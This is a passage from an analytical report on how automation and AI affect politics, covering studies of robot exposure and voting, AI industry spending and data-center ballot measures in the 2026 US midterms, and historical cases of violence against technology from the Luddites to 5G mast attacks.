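Using the estimate based on 1980 industries, Frey and colleagues calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency, if the rise in exposure had been 95% smaller. That result is fragile, because her calculated margin in Pennsylvania is only 0.01 percentage points. If the true gap was 0.4 points instead of 0.9, the same calculation has Clinton winning only Michigan, and Trump still becomes president. The election was so close that almost anything that moved a few votes could have decided it.

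*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) covers more elections, 83 national votes in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. Companies buy more robots when business is good, and voters may prefer established parties in good times, so simply comparing robot adoption with votes could understate the effect. Anelli and colleagues therefore predicted each country's robot adoption from adoption in the other countries, which its own politics is unlikely to have influenced. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average) in a region's exposure to robots raised the radical right's vote share, which averaged 5.7%, by 1.8 percentage points.

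Anelli and colleagues also tested whether the people exposed to robots were themselves voting for the radical right. A person's current job can hide this exposure, because a car worker replaced by a robot may now clean a restaurant and would be counted as safe from robots. The researchers therefore used age, sex, education and region to estimate what job each of about 98,000 survey respondents would probably have had in the early 1990s, and how easily a machine could do it. They then multiplied this vulnerability by the pace of robot adoption in the person's country. An increase of one standard deviation in the combined measure made people 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right. With a different measure of jobs' vulnerability to automation, the effect was 1.3 points.

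Education affects voting for many reasons besides robots, which is a problem for any measure that uses it. When Anelli and colleagues also allowed for people's occupational class and values, the larger estimate fell from 2.8 points to about 2.1. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), the published version of the research, covers 13 countries and still finds an effect after allowing for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, reports that in this version people with high exposure were 3.5 points more likely to vote for the radical right than people with low exposure.

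These effects are large for parties that then averaged about 5% of the vote. They are also evidence that a technology can change elections without becoming a campaign issue. Frey and colleagues note that Trump "barely mentioned technology at all".

### Why the losers did not vote against robots

Most voters gave little thought to automation. When the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, asked people in 2016 to name the country's most important problem, three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. But Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of out-of-work Americans aged 25 to 54, in which 35% gave technology replacing jobs as a reason and 32% gave jobs going overseas. In 2017, 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines. Many people would evidently agree that machines take jobs if a pollster suggested it, but politicians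 seldom raised the idea.

Andrew Yang did make job losses from technology the centre of his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, but he won few votes. So other politicians' silence on the issue cannot be the whole explanation.

Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, think that automation and moving jobs abroad have different political effects because they differ in who gains. When a company moves a factory abroad, foreign workers get the jobs, and a politician can turn voters against them. If the company buys a robot instead, no rival group takes the work. In an experiment with 3,505 US citizens, layoffs due to new technology increased demand for a populist response less than layoffs due to jobs moving abroad. People who believed that the layoffs fell mainly on white workers reacted most strongly to jobs moving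 abroad.

This blame is sometimes misplaced. In the 2016 survey, Americans whose jobs were at greater risk of automation were more hostile to immigration and trade agreements, even among people who faced little foreign competition, such as teachers and restaurant staff. Telling people about automation doesn't seem to correct it. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave people evidence that automation threatened more jobs than trade or immigration did. Their views on trade and immigration did not change.

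It is also puzzling that people who lost out to automation did not turn to the left, which traditionally offers unemployment benefits and redistribution. Anelli and colleagues found that exposure to robots reduced support for mainstream left parties that favoured free trade, and had no clear effect on support for left parties that opposed it. They suggest that centre-left and centre-right parties had become too alike on economic policy, and that voters no longer believed promises of compensation after the financial crisis. Automation also weakened the unions that had linked factory workers to the left, because it moved jobs out of the factories where unions were strong. Radical-right parties promised to protect workers and restore an older way of life, without having to say which cause of decline they would reverse.

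AI may be easier to blame for job losses than robots were, because many people have heard of Elon Musk and Sam Altman, while few could name a company that makes welding robots. If Baccini and colleagues are right that voters respond to a visible group of winners, technology billionaires could become that group. But people may still blame immigrants. In the 2023 survey by Borwein and colleagues, the people who expected AI to replace workers also wanted limits on immigration.

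### Losing respect as well as income

In *The Politics of Social Status*, Gidron and Hall (2017) argue that people who lost out economically chose parties that talked mostly about immigrants and the nation partly because they felt they had lost respect as well as money. They define subjective social status as the esteem people believe others give them, and measure it by asking survey respondents to place themselves on a ten-step ladder.

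In 15 countries in 2009, people who placed themselves lower in social status were more likely to have voted for the populist right. The predicted chance of such a vote was about 6% for people of medium-high status and about 11% for those of medium-low status, even after Gidron and Hall allowed for occupation, education and income. They also found that, between surveys from the late 1980s or early 1990s and surveys from about 2014, the self-reported status of men without a college education fell relative to the national average in ten of 12 countries.

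Gidron and Hall attribute the fall in status to economic and cultural changes that reinforced each other. Secure factory jobs disappeared, and people came to admire skill and enterprise more than hard work. Women's status rose over the same period, which may have troubled men who had little other source of prestige. People whose status feels threatened tend to become more hostile to outsiders, and appeals to national greatness offer them another source of pride. Gidron and Hall caution that they found an association in survey data and cannot prove that lost status led anyone to vote as they did.

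The difference between having little status and fearing its loss matters for conflict over AI. Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, describes the far right's core supporters as people who believe they have something to lose, not necessarily those at the bottom. Gidron and Hall expected the same pattern, with support peaking a few steps above the bottom, but found less of it than they predicted.

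Society came to value expertise more as it valued hard work less, and AI could now reduce the value it places on the expertise of lawyers, programmers and translators. A lawyer could keep the same salary and still resent doing little more than checking a machine's work. But graduates tend to be more comfortable than other voters with immigration and cultural change, so the message that attracted former factory workers may not attract them. They could just as plausibly turn against technology companies, or not act on their resentment politically at all.

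### How AI-exposed workers vote

Three works from 2025 examine how exposure to AI relates to voting, and each links it to a different political camp.

| Work | Who or what was exposed | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Antoniades and colleagues | US counties with more demand for AI skills | Democrats |
| *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* | Western European workers in exposed occupations | The mainstream right |
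| Duris | Low-skilled European workers in exposed jobs | The populist right |

*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compares American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. It measures growth in the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills, giving more weight to occupations that were common in the county in 2009. A one-standard-deviation increase, or about 0.1% in AI's share of vacancies, raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points relative to other counties. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning counties and about 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

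Antoniades and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that companies that adopt AI expand and hire, and moderate voters reward the president's party for the prosperity. The second is that the new jobs attract graduates, who tend to vote Democratic anyway. But a Democrat was president the whole time ChatGPT and similar systems were spreading, so the study can't separate a reward for the left from a reward for whoever was in office. If prosperity was the reason, AI hiring under Trump should help Republicans. The effect is also surprisingly large for such a small change in vacancies. Although the study allowed for robots, import competition and the Covid-19 pandemic, the counties that hired AI specialists may have differed in some other way.

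*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which combines survey data with experiments, links exposure to AI in Western Europe with more support for the mainstream right and less support for redistribution, the left and the populist right. The proposed reason is that workers in exposed occupations mostly expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. People who expect to earn more have less reason to want higher taxes or to support a party that promises to overturn the system.

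*AI, Political Opinion, and Behavior* (Duris, 2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, uses European survey data from 2015 to 2024 and separates workers exposed to AI by skill. Low-skilled workers in exposed jobs wanted more redistribution and less immigration, but only their views on immigration were reflected in their votes, which went to the populist right. The pattern is the same for exposure to robots.

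The two European results conflict less than they seem to. If 80 of every 100 exposed workers were professionals who expected to gain and 20 were clerks or call-centre staff who expected to lose, the average would show satisfied voters moving towards the mainstream right even if all 20 had moved to the populist right. A master's thesis is a weak basis for a firm conclusion, but studies that report only the average exposed worker cannot rule out a populist shift among those who expect to lose.

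The American and Western European results about the left are harder to reconcile. Antoniades and colleagues studied places, where newcomers and local prosperity can change the vote, while the European research covers workers in particular occupations. A programmer who moves to a growing city could add a Democratic vote there without AI having changed their opinions. The parties also differ, as the Democrats attract many well-paid graduates who might choose a centre-right party in a country with more parties.

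None of these results shows how people vote after losing their jobs to AI, because that had happened to too few people. Antoniades and colleagues cite 2025 research in which AI had made some companies more reluctant to hire for entry-level jobs, and other research from that year that found no systematic evidence of widespread job loss. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the findings describe an early period when winners probably outnumbered losers. A forecaster should not assume that exposed workers will stay content if employers begin to replace them in large numbers.

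### Which American party would take up job losses?

If that happened in the United States, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects Democrats to be more likely than Republicans to campaign against it. Writing before the 2026 midterm elections, he gave four reasons:

- An attack on AI companies suits Democrats who already campaign against large corporations, and the Trump administration's friendship with technology executives makes Republicans an easy target.
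- Republicans hold the presidency while AI spreads, and voters seldom believe a party that campaigns against something it has presided over. Turning against AI would also cost the party donors and split its coalition.
- AI threatens office jobs more than manual ones, and junior jobs more than senior ones. The workers most at risk are therefore disproportionately young and urban, and many of them vote Democratic.
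- Republicans have an alternative story to tell, in which the country loses some office jobs but gains manual ones building data centers and power plants.

Leicht says that either party could still turn against AI. He also concedes that anxiety about jobs matters more than actual losses, and may not closely follow exposure to AI. Bloom and Makridis found a wider party gap in fear of job loss at the start of 2026, which gives his view some early support.

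The robot studies suggest a serious objection. In Europe, people harmed by automation had economic reasons to vote for the left, but they moved to the radical right. If clerks and call-centre workers respond as factory workers did, a Republican such as Josh Hawley could win them over by attacking both technology companies and immigration. Leicht would reply that the party's ties to the industry make this message hard to believe while Trump is president. That is probably true, but it would no longer hold if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028. The new president would preside over the next wave of layoffs, and Republicans could campaign against the layoffs as outsiders.

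Leicht's fourth reason also has a weakness, because some of the strongest resistance to data centers has come from the rural, Republican places that are supposed to welcome the jobs. Construction workers may be grateful for a project that their neighbours are trying to stop.

### Would the losers remain a group?

Job losses would support a cleavage only if the people who suffered them stayed worse off for long enough to organise. Frey and colleagues contrast Britain during industrialisation with twentieth-century America. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46% while real wages rose by only 14%, and hand-loom weavers' earnings fell to bare subsistence. Workers petitioned Parliament against machines, and some, including the Luddites, destroyed them. In twentieth-century America, telephone operators and dockworkers also lost their jobs to machines, but no lasting movement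 against automation formed. Manufacturing was growing, education was improving and most workers could move into better-paid jobs.

How long the decline lasts may therefore matter as much as how many people lose their jobs. A sudden wave of redundancies could decide an election, but its political effect could then fade as people found new work. A gradual shift into worse jobs, like the one that followed factory automation, would attract less attention at first but could sustain a grievance for decades.

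People who lost office work to AI would be harder to organise than factory workers. Translators often work alone, programmers seldom belong to unions, and call-centre staff may have little in common with either. Hollywood's writers could bargain over AI because they already had a union and could stop production. Graduates who can't find work have no workplace to strike in, though those who entered the job market in the same bad years would at least share an age and a grievance. However, young people have so far been more optimistic about AI than older people.

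Like the unions, even a well-organised group of displaced workers might settle for retraining or compensation. Leicht warns that worries about jobs may not produce support for strict regulation of AI, because parties may prefer other remedies.

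## What did the 2026 US elections show?

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of Congress, and voters in dozens of communities decided whether to restrict data centers. It was the first national election in which AI companies and their investors spent tens of millions of dollars while candidates in many states campaigned against data centers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win key races. That may be right, but Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, including in places where AI hardly came up.

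### Where the money went

The most widely quoted total, $250 million, covers AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). A later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026), puts crypto's share at $170 million. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which is consistent with the figure in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026) of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

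The distinction matters because the industries' most expensive defeat had nothing to do with AI. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate from Ohio, but he won. That was about six-sevenths of the $74.7 million that White had counted by the next morning on the losing side of competitive races. AI money made up roughly $7 million of the total.

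Most of the AI money came from two networks: Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, and Public First, which wants stronger ones. The table uses figures from Citation Needed's spending tracker and Citation Needed's *Public First*. The figures for the Public First network run only to 22 October.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spent on races | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |
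| Number of races | 50 | 14 |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | None |
| Opposing Republicans | None | $0.8 million |
| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Public First appears to favour Democrats only because of the race of Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York. In its other races, it spent $6.5 million supporting Republicans and $2.4 million supporting Democrats. Leading the Future also gave more support to Republicans than to Democrats. The two networks disagree about regulation, but this did not lead them to back different parties in 2026.

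Donors are harder to trace on the safety side because the network's non-profit parent, described in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), does not have to name them. According to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), that parent supplied about $7.9 million of the $8.4 million that the network's Republican arm had raised by the end of September. Anthropic gave to the parent on condition that none of Anthropic's money goes to elections. Other companies spent outside both networks. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta funded super PACs in Texas and California, and that Meta and Google both backed one for California's legislative races.

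Voters heard little about AI from most of this advertising. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois Democratic primaries in March, AI and crypto groups paid for television spots and fliers that only occasionally alluded to their industries. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, ran a more direct advertisement in Kansas, praising AI and warning that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it "for their benefit". Leading the Future began to defend data centers openly only in mid-October, through a new committee, Building the Future, which spent $2.5 million. Because the industry seldom made a public case for AI, the election was a poor test of whether such a case can win votes.

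### The contest over Alex Bores

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal filings for The Intercept. Of that, $21.3 million went to one contest, the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed Bores, who had written New York's AI safety bill, and Public First supported him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher total for that contest, apparently because it includes other super PACs that favour AI safety rules.

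Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing Bores, who supports AI regulation. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher also supports AI regulation, having co-sponsored the same AI safety bill, and he supports a moratorium on building data centers. On the night of the primary, he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

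The two sides drew different lessons from Bores' defeat. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future claimed no credit for the defeat and said the network would keep backing candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

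Calvin's explanation leaves out the $13 million to $19 million that Public First and its allies spent promoting Bores, which could by itself have made an obscure legislator competitive. Lasher, the expected winner, also had help, including $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Since the two leading candidates agreed on AI, the result can't show whether Manhattan's Democrats wanted it regulated.

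Adam Kovacevich, founder of the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show them what happens to someone who regulates AI without consulting the industry, and Public First wanted to show them that such a person would have protection. The threat did not deter Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PACs and won his race for the state Senate.

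Both networks did well in the other primaries. A CNBC analysis from July, which the Office of Rep. Lieu republished, found that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. These records are weak evidence of influence, because both networks mostly supported people who were likely to win. If Leading the Future had picked 26 candidates who each already had a 90% chance of winning, it could have expected 23 or 24 victories even if its support changed no votes.

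Combining AI and crypto spending also distorted accounts of the primaries. Fortune reported that the two industries had "spent big and lost often" in Illinois, while Fox News reported that Leading the Future counted the state among its successes. The crypto industry had the largest losses in Illinois, including $10.3 million spent failing to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Senate nomination. Leading the Future's only losing candidate there was Jesse Jackson Jr., on whom it had spent $1.4 million.

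### South Carolina and the other close races

Leading the Future became much more cautious after the primaries. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told The Intercept that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future may also have wanted allies in both parties, which would give it good reason to stay out of the races that decide which party controls Congress.

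Its largest bet in a competitive general election was on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. She was running with Trump's endorsement for the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. In August, Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* (2026) called her the heavy favourite in a state where Democrats had not won a Senate election since 1998. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won the election.

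Estimates of the AI money behind Graham range from $4.1 million the morning after the election to $5.2 million on Citation Needed's tracker a month later, probably because of late filings. Some of it paid for advertising in her primary runoff. The sum was not enormous for a Senate race. Andrews had raised $10.8 million by the end of June, according to News From The States, and the main super PACs that had supported Lindsey Graham had switched to his sister.

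Graham might well have lost even without the industry's help. Before the vote, a Democratic senator told Semafor (*'A path to victory'*) that voters were angry about how long the current war had lasted, and named South Carolina as a race to watch. Republicans also lost Senate races in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, and in Texas, where White lists crypto money but none from AI. The nickname may have hurt Graham, but nobody has shown that it caused her defeat.

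The other competitive races support the same conclusion. The table shows the AI spending that White reported the next morning, including some from the primaries.

| Race | AI spending | Result for that side |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for a Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for a Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Lost |
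| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for a Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for a Republican (Public First) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for a Republican (Leading the Future) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $612,000 against the same Republican (Guardrails Alliance) | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against a Republican (Public First) | Won |
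| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for a Republican (Public First) | Won |

Party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. Public First wanted the same kind of safety rules in Alabama as in Colorado, but it lost where it backed a Republican and won where it opposed one. The only exception is Nebraska, where the Republican also benefited from $13.5 million in crypto money. A fairer test of AI money would compare Republicans who received it with similar Republicans who did not, in districts with the same voting history, but a handful of close races is too few for that comparison.

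### Forty-one votes on data centers

Local ballot measures give clearer evidence than candidate races because voters decided a single question. Most of the 41 measures proposed a ban, a moratorium or tighter zoning rules for data centers. The industry lost 40 of the 41 by Stan's count, and all but two according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

The communities that voted on these measures probably don't represent the country, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where people already oppose a project. But the exit polls suggest they were not very unusual. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that large majorities of voters opposed a data center in their own community, nationally and in every Senate battleground state. Most Republicans were also opposed.

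The votes are strong evidence that Americans don't want to live near data centers or pay for their power, but weak evidence that they want to slow AI research. Reason reports that voters' main worry about data centers is higher electricity prices, and nothing on these ballots would have limited what an AI model may do.

Not every politician who tolerated data centers lost. In June, the Republican congressman Blake Moore won his primary in Utah against a challenger who attacked his position on a huge proposed data center. Moore declined to oppose the project, stressed that data centers were important to national security, and asked for local communities to have a say over water.

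### Did the issue change anyone's vote?

Over half of voters told exit pollsters that AI data centers were a major factor in their vote, but in an October NBC News poll, 3% named data centers as the country's most important issue. A voter can call several issues major but name only one as the most important. The exit poll question therefore overstates how many votes depended on data centers, while the NBC question leaves out people who cared about them as part of the cost of living.

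CBS News also found that most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats, but this doesn't show that the opposition benefited the party, as CBS concluded. In a group of 100 voters, 54 might always vote Democratic and 46 always Republican. If 45 of the Democrats and 30 of the Republicans opposed a local data center, 60% of the opponents would have voted Democratic without anyone changing sides. In the actual elections, Republicans who disliked data centers still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so party loyalty evidently mattered more to most of them.

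Reason cites an analysis, posted on social media, in which Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Operatives from both parties had also said before the vote that the message was performing badly. Reason suggests that Democrats struggled to stand out by opposing data centers because candidates of both parties had turned against them. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult districts may have been more willing to try a new message. Without a comparison of similar districts, the advertising results can't show which explanation is right.

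Another poll, by Hart Research, was more favourable to the Democrats, who had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the poll, has an interest in persuading Democrats to campaign on the issue. A similar lead in independent polls would be an early sign that voters had begun to associate data centers with one party. In September, they had not clearly done so with AI as a whole.

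### Rival explanations, and what happened next

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although several Republicans it had supported also lost. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), published in *The Intercept*, presented them as a revolt against "tech oligarchs". *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that supports data centers, agreed that voters had punished Trump for defending data centers, but conceded that he and his party were unpopular on nearly every issue.

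People in the industry had begun to doubt their strategy before the vote. In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. After the vote, Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future copied much of Fairshake's approach, including its support for safe candidates, so any overall success rate it publishes will need the same breakdown.

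The defeats could still change how politicians behave. Super PACs influence many more lawmakers than they spend money on, because lawmakers fear becoming the next target. After 2026, a legislator who wants to regulate AI can point to Lasher and Fiefia as evidence that it doesn't have to end a career. But Bores lost, and $8 million is still a frightening sum in most House primaries.

The industry's most visible public response was advertising. Crawford (2026), in *Data Centers Strike Back*, traced a television advertisement in the Washington area to Virginia Connects, part of a national campaign by the Data Center Coalition. The advertisement promised jobs, lower bills and clean energy, and a version in Oregon differed only in the state's name. The group had booked 267 spots on one station for $243,425. Crawford describes the campaign as a reaction to the election, but the booking ran from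 26 October to 15 November, so the coalition must have planned it before the votes came in. The promise of lower bills suggests that the companies, too, see electricity prices as their main problem.

Among Democrats, the new governors have the most immediate power to act. Candidates who had taken a hard line on data centers ended long periods of Republican control in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The winners take office in January 2027. All three states have many data centers, so restrictions there would affect the industry more than dozens of local bans.

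Republican politicians now have to choose between Trump's support for data centers and the views of most of their own voters. If they side with Trump, the parties will have taken opposing positions, which is the first step in issue evolution. If they side with their voters, both parties could restrict data centers with little conflict between them, as governments of the left and right did with GM crops in Europe.

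## When do conflicts over technology turn violent?

Most of the voters who opposed data centers on local ballots in November 2026 won. Researchers who study political violence would expect this to make attacks less likely. The usual explanation is that people turn to violence when they feel harmed, see no legitimate way to put it right, and can identify somebody to blame. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher at the Royal Military College of Canada, finds this pattern in attacks on technology over two centuries and argues that it could recur with AI.

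Five well-known cases allow a rough test: the Luddites, the Swing riots, the Earth and Animal Liberation Fronts, Ted Kaczynski, and the burning of 5G phone masts. Some of the people involved attacked property and others attacked people. These two kinds of violence need separate forecasts because many people who would destroy a machine would not attack its owner.

### The Luddites

The first Luddites were framework knitters, who made stockings in the villages around Nottingham. Most knitters rented their frames, and merchants called hosiers paid them by the piece. In 1811 trade was collapsing, food was expensive after poor harvests and hosiers were cutting rates. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, shows that the knitters objected to low pay and "wide frames", not to machinery as such. Less skilled workers could use wide frames to make flat cloth, which was cut up and sewn into cheap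 stockings. At one hosier's house in November 1811, attackers smashed the wide frames but left the standard ones alone.

The knitters also tried to bargain. After a crowd broke fifty frames in March 1811, hosiers recommended a return to the old rates, and the agreement seems to have held through the summer. It broke down in the autumn and the attacks resumed. Hosiers then made new offers and the violence eased, until it became clear that many hosiers would ignore any agreement. By the end of January 1812 the Luddites were destroying nearly a hundred frames a week. Since trade unions were illegal, the knitters had few other ways to hold employers to a deal. The sequence is good evidence that legitimate channels matter, because violence fell when employers negotiated and rose when the agreements failed.

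In Yorkshire, the Luddites were croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand. They had asked Parliament to enforce old laws against one kind of finishing machine, but Parliament repealed the laws in 1809. Mill owners then installed shearing frames, which threatened to eliminate the croppers' trade. Croppers began breaking the frames in February 1812, and in April a group of them murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall.

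The government sent thousands of troops and made frame-breaking punishable by death. Nottingham's authorities had already offered £2,000 in rewards, with little success, because much of the community supported the Luddites. The town clerk warned that the death penalty would make informers even less willing to talk. Randall agrees that the new law was useless for prosecutions, but thinks the law and the extra troops together changed the mood. In January 1813, after trials at York, the authorities hanged 17 men.

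The end of the Nottinghamshire campaign fits the theory less well. The knitters turned to petitioning Parliament to regulate their trade, and the House of Lords rejected their bill in July 1812. If closed political channels were enough to cause violence, this defeat should have restarted the campaign at full strength. Instead, only smaller outbreaks continued until 1816, apparently because fear of being hanged still deterred the knitters after their petition failed.

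### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 were much larger. Farm labourers and village craftsmen in 45 counties took part in more than 3,000 incidents, including arson, attacks on officials and the destruction of threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. They signed threatening letters as the fictional "Captain Swing". Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

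Historians have also blamed the riots on bad weather, Irish immigration, poor relief and news of revolution in France. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that scholars had greatly exaggerated workers' fear of machines as a cause. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested how much this fear mattered with data on 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. They identified parishes with threshing machines from farm advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from surveys of agriculture. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of the others.

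That gap doesn't prove that machines caused riots. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or something else might have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to isolate the machines' effect. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines. Clay is unlikely to have affected rioting in other ways, and before 1830 parishes with a lot of clay had no less unrest than others.

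In this test, each recorded machine led to about 6.5 additional riots, compared with about 0.4 in a simpler analysis that allowed for population, occupations and location. The larger estimate should be treated with caution because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Caprettini and Voth had records of only a fraction of the machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised a machine in just 36 of them. If the records captured one machine in nine everywhere, each real machine would account for roughly 0.7 riots, which is still a large effect.

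Whether labourers had other ways to make a living also seems to have mattered. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily find other work, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which poor families once kept animals. These comparisons don't use the soil test, so they are weaker evidence of cause. They suggest that the usual explanation should count leaving for another job as a legitimate alternative to violence.

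Labourers could not vote in 1830 and had little hope of help from Parliament. The army suppressed the riots, and judges passed 252 death sentences, of which only 19 were carried out. Yet the rioters may have achieved part of their aim. *Rage against the machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2018), a policy brief on an earlier version of the research, reported that farmers in places with unrest afterwards avoided installing threshing machines and other new machines. Inventors closer to the riots also took out fewer patents, a pattern absent before 1830. The 2020 article leaves out these results, so they are less secure than the finding that machines caused riots. If they are right, machine-breaking can slow a technology even when the government suppresses it.

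### Arsonists, a bomber and the phone masts

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) and Animal Liberation Front (ALF) were loose networks of activists who damaged property they associated with harm to nature or animals. Their targets included laboratories and experimental GM crops, but also many things that had little to do with new technology. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* counts more than 189 acts of vandalism and arson over three decades, none of them fatal. The FBI estimated more than 600 criminal acts between 1996 and 2002 alone, a higher figure presumably because it included minor ones. The damage over about six years came to $43 million, including $12 million from one fire at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, in 1998.

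American environmentalists had far more legal options than the Luddites. They could vote, lobby and go to court, and they had won major laws that way. Environmental groups had sued to stop the Vail resort from expanding into a forest, but they lost shortly before the fire. An arsonist could take that loss to mean that legal channels were closed, even though the court had heard the case. The networks declined after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the government gave domestic terrorism much more attention. An FBI investigation called Operation Backfire then led to the arrest of many ELF members, some of whom informed on the others.

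Kaczynski's campaign fits the usual explanation worst. He acted alone, sending or planting 16 bombs that killed three people and injured 23. His victims included computer scientists, a geneticist and an airline executive, whom he treated as representatives of the industrial system. He was free to publish and campaign, but he wanted industrial society to collapse, and he could not have achieved that through courts or elections. His attacks stopped because the FBI caught him in April 1996, after his brother recognised the ideas and style of the manifesto that *The Washington Post* had printed in 1995.

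In the spring of 2020, a rumour circulated online that 5G phone networks caused or spread Covid-19. People attacked about 90 masts in the United Kingdom and others in countries including the Netherlands and Canada. The attackers acted out of fear of a harm that did not exist. The rumour was only a few months old, so most of them had had little time to try a legal remedy. Arrests, the removal of false claims from social media and fading interest probably all helped to end the attacks, though it is hard to say which mattered most.

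| Case | Who acted | Scale | Were legitimate channels closed? | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, from 1811 | Skilled textile workers | About 1,000 frames in the first three months, and a few attacks on people | Largely | Troops, hangings and some concessions |
| Swing riots, 1830–32 | Farm labourers and craftsmen | More than 3,000 incidents | Largely | Troops and mass trials |
| ELF and ALF, mainly the 1980s to 2000s | Small groups of activists | Hundreds of attacks on property, no deaths | No, though activists often lost | Arrests and informers |
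| Kaczynski, 1978–95 | One man | 16 bombs, three deaths | No, but none could deliver his aim | His brother identified him |
| 5G masts, 2020 | Scattered individuals | About 90 masts in the UK | Hardly tried | Unclear |

The attackers felt harmed and had a target in all five cases, but legitimate channels were actually closed only to the Luddites and the Swing rioters. Veilleux-Lepage's version of the theory requires only that the channels seem closed. It therefore fits all five cases, but it is hard to disprove, because almost anyone who commits political violence can say that peaceful methods had failed. A fair test would have to measure what people believed before they attacked.

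A lack of peaceful channels for grievances is much better at explaining why thousands of ordinary workers joined a campaign, and why their neighbours protected them, than why the mathematician Ted Kaczynski built bombs. Choosing five violent cases also makes it easy to overlook people who had the same grievances and stayed peaceful. The study of threshing machines is stronger evidence than the other four histories because most of the parishes it covers had no riot and can be compared with those that did.

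### Three kinds of grievance

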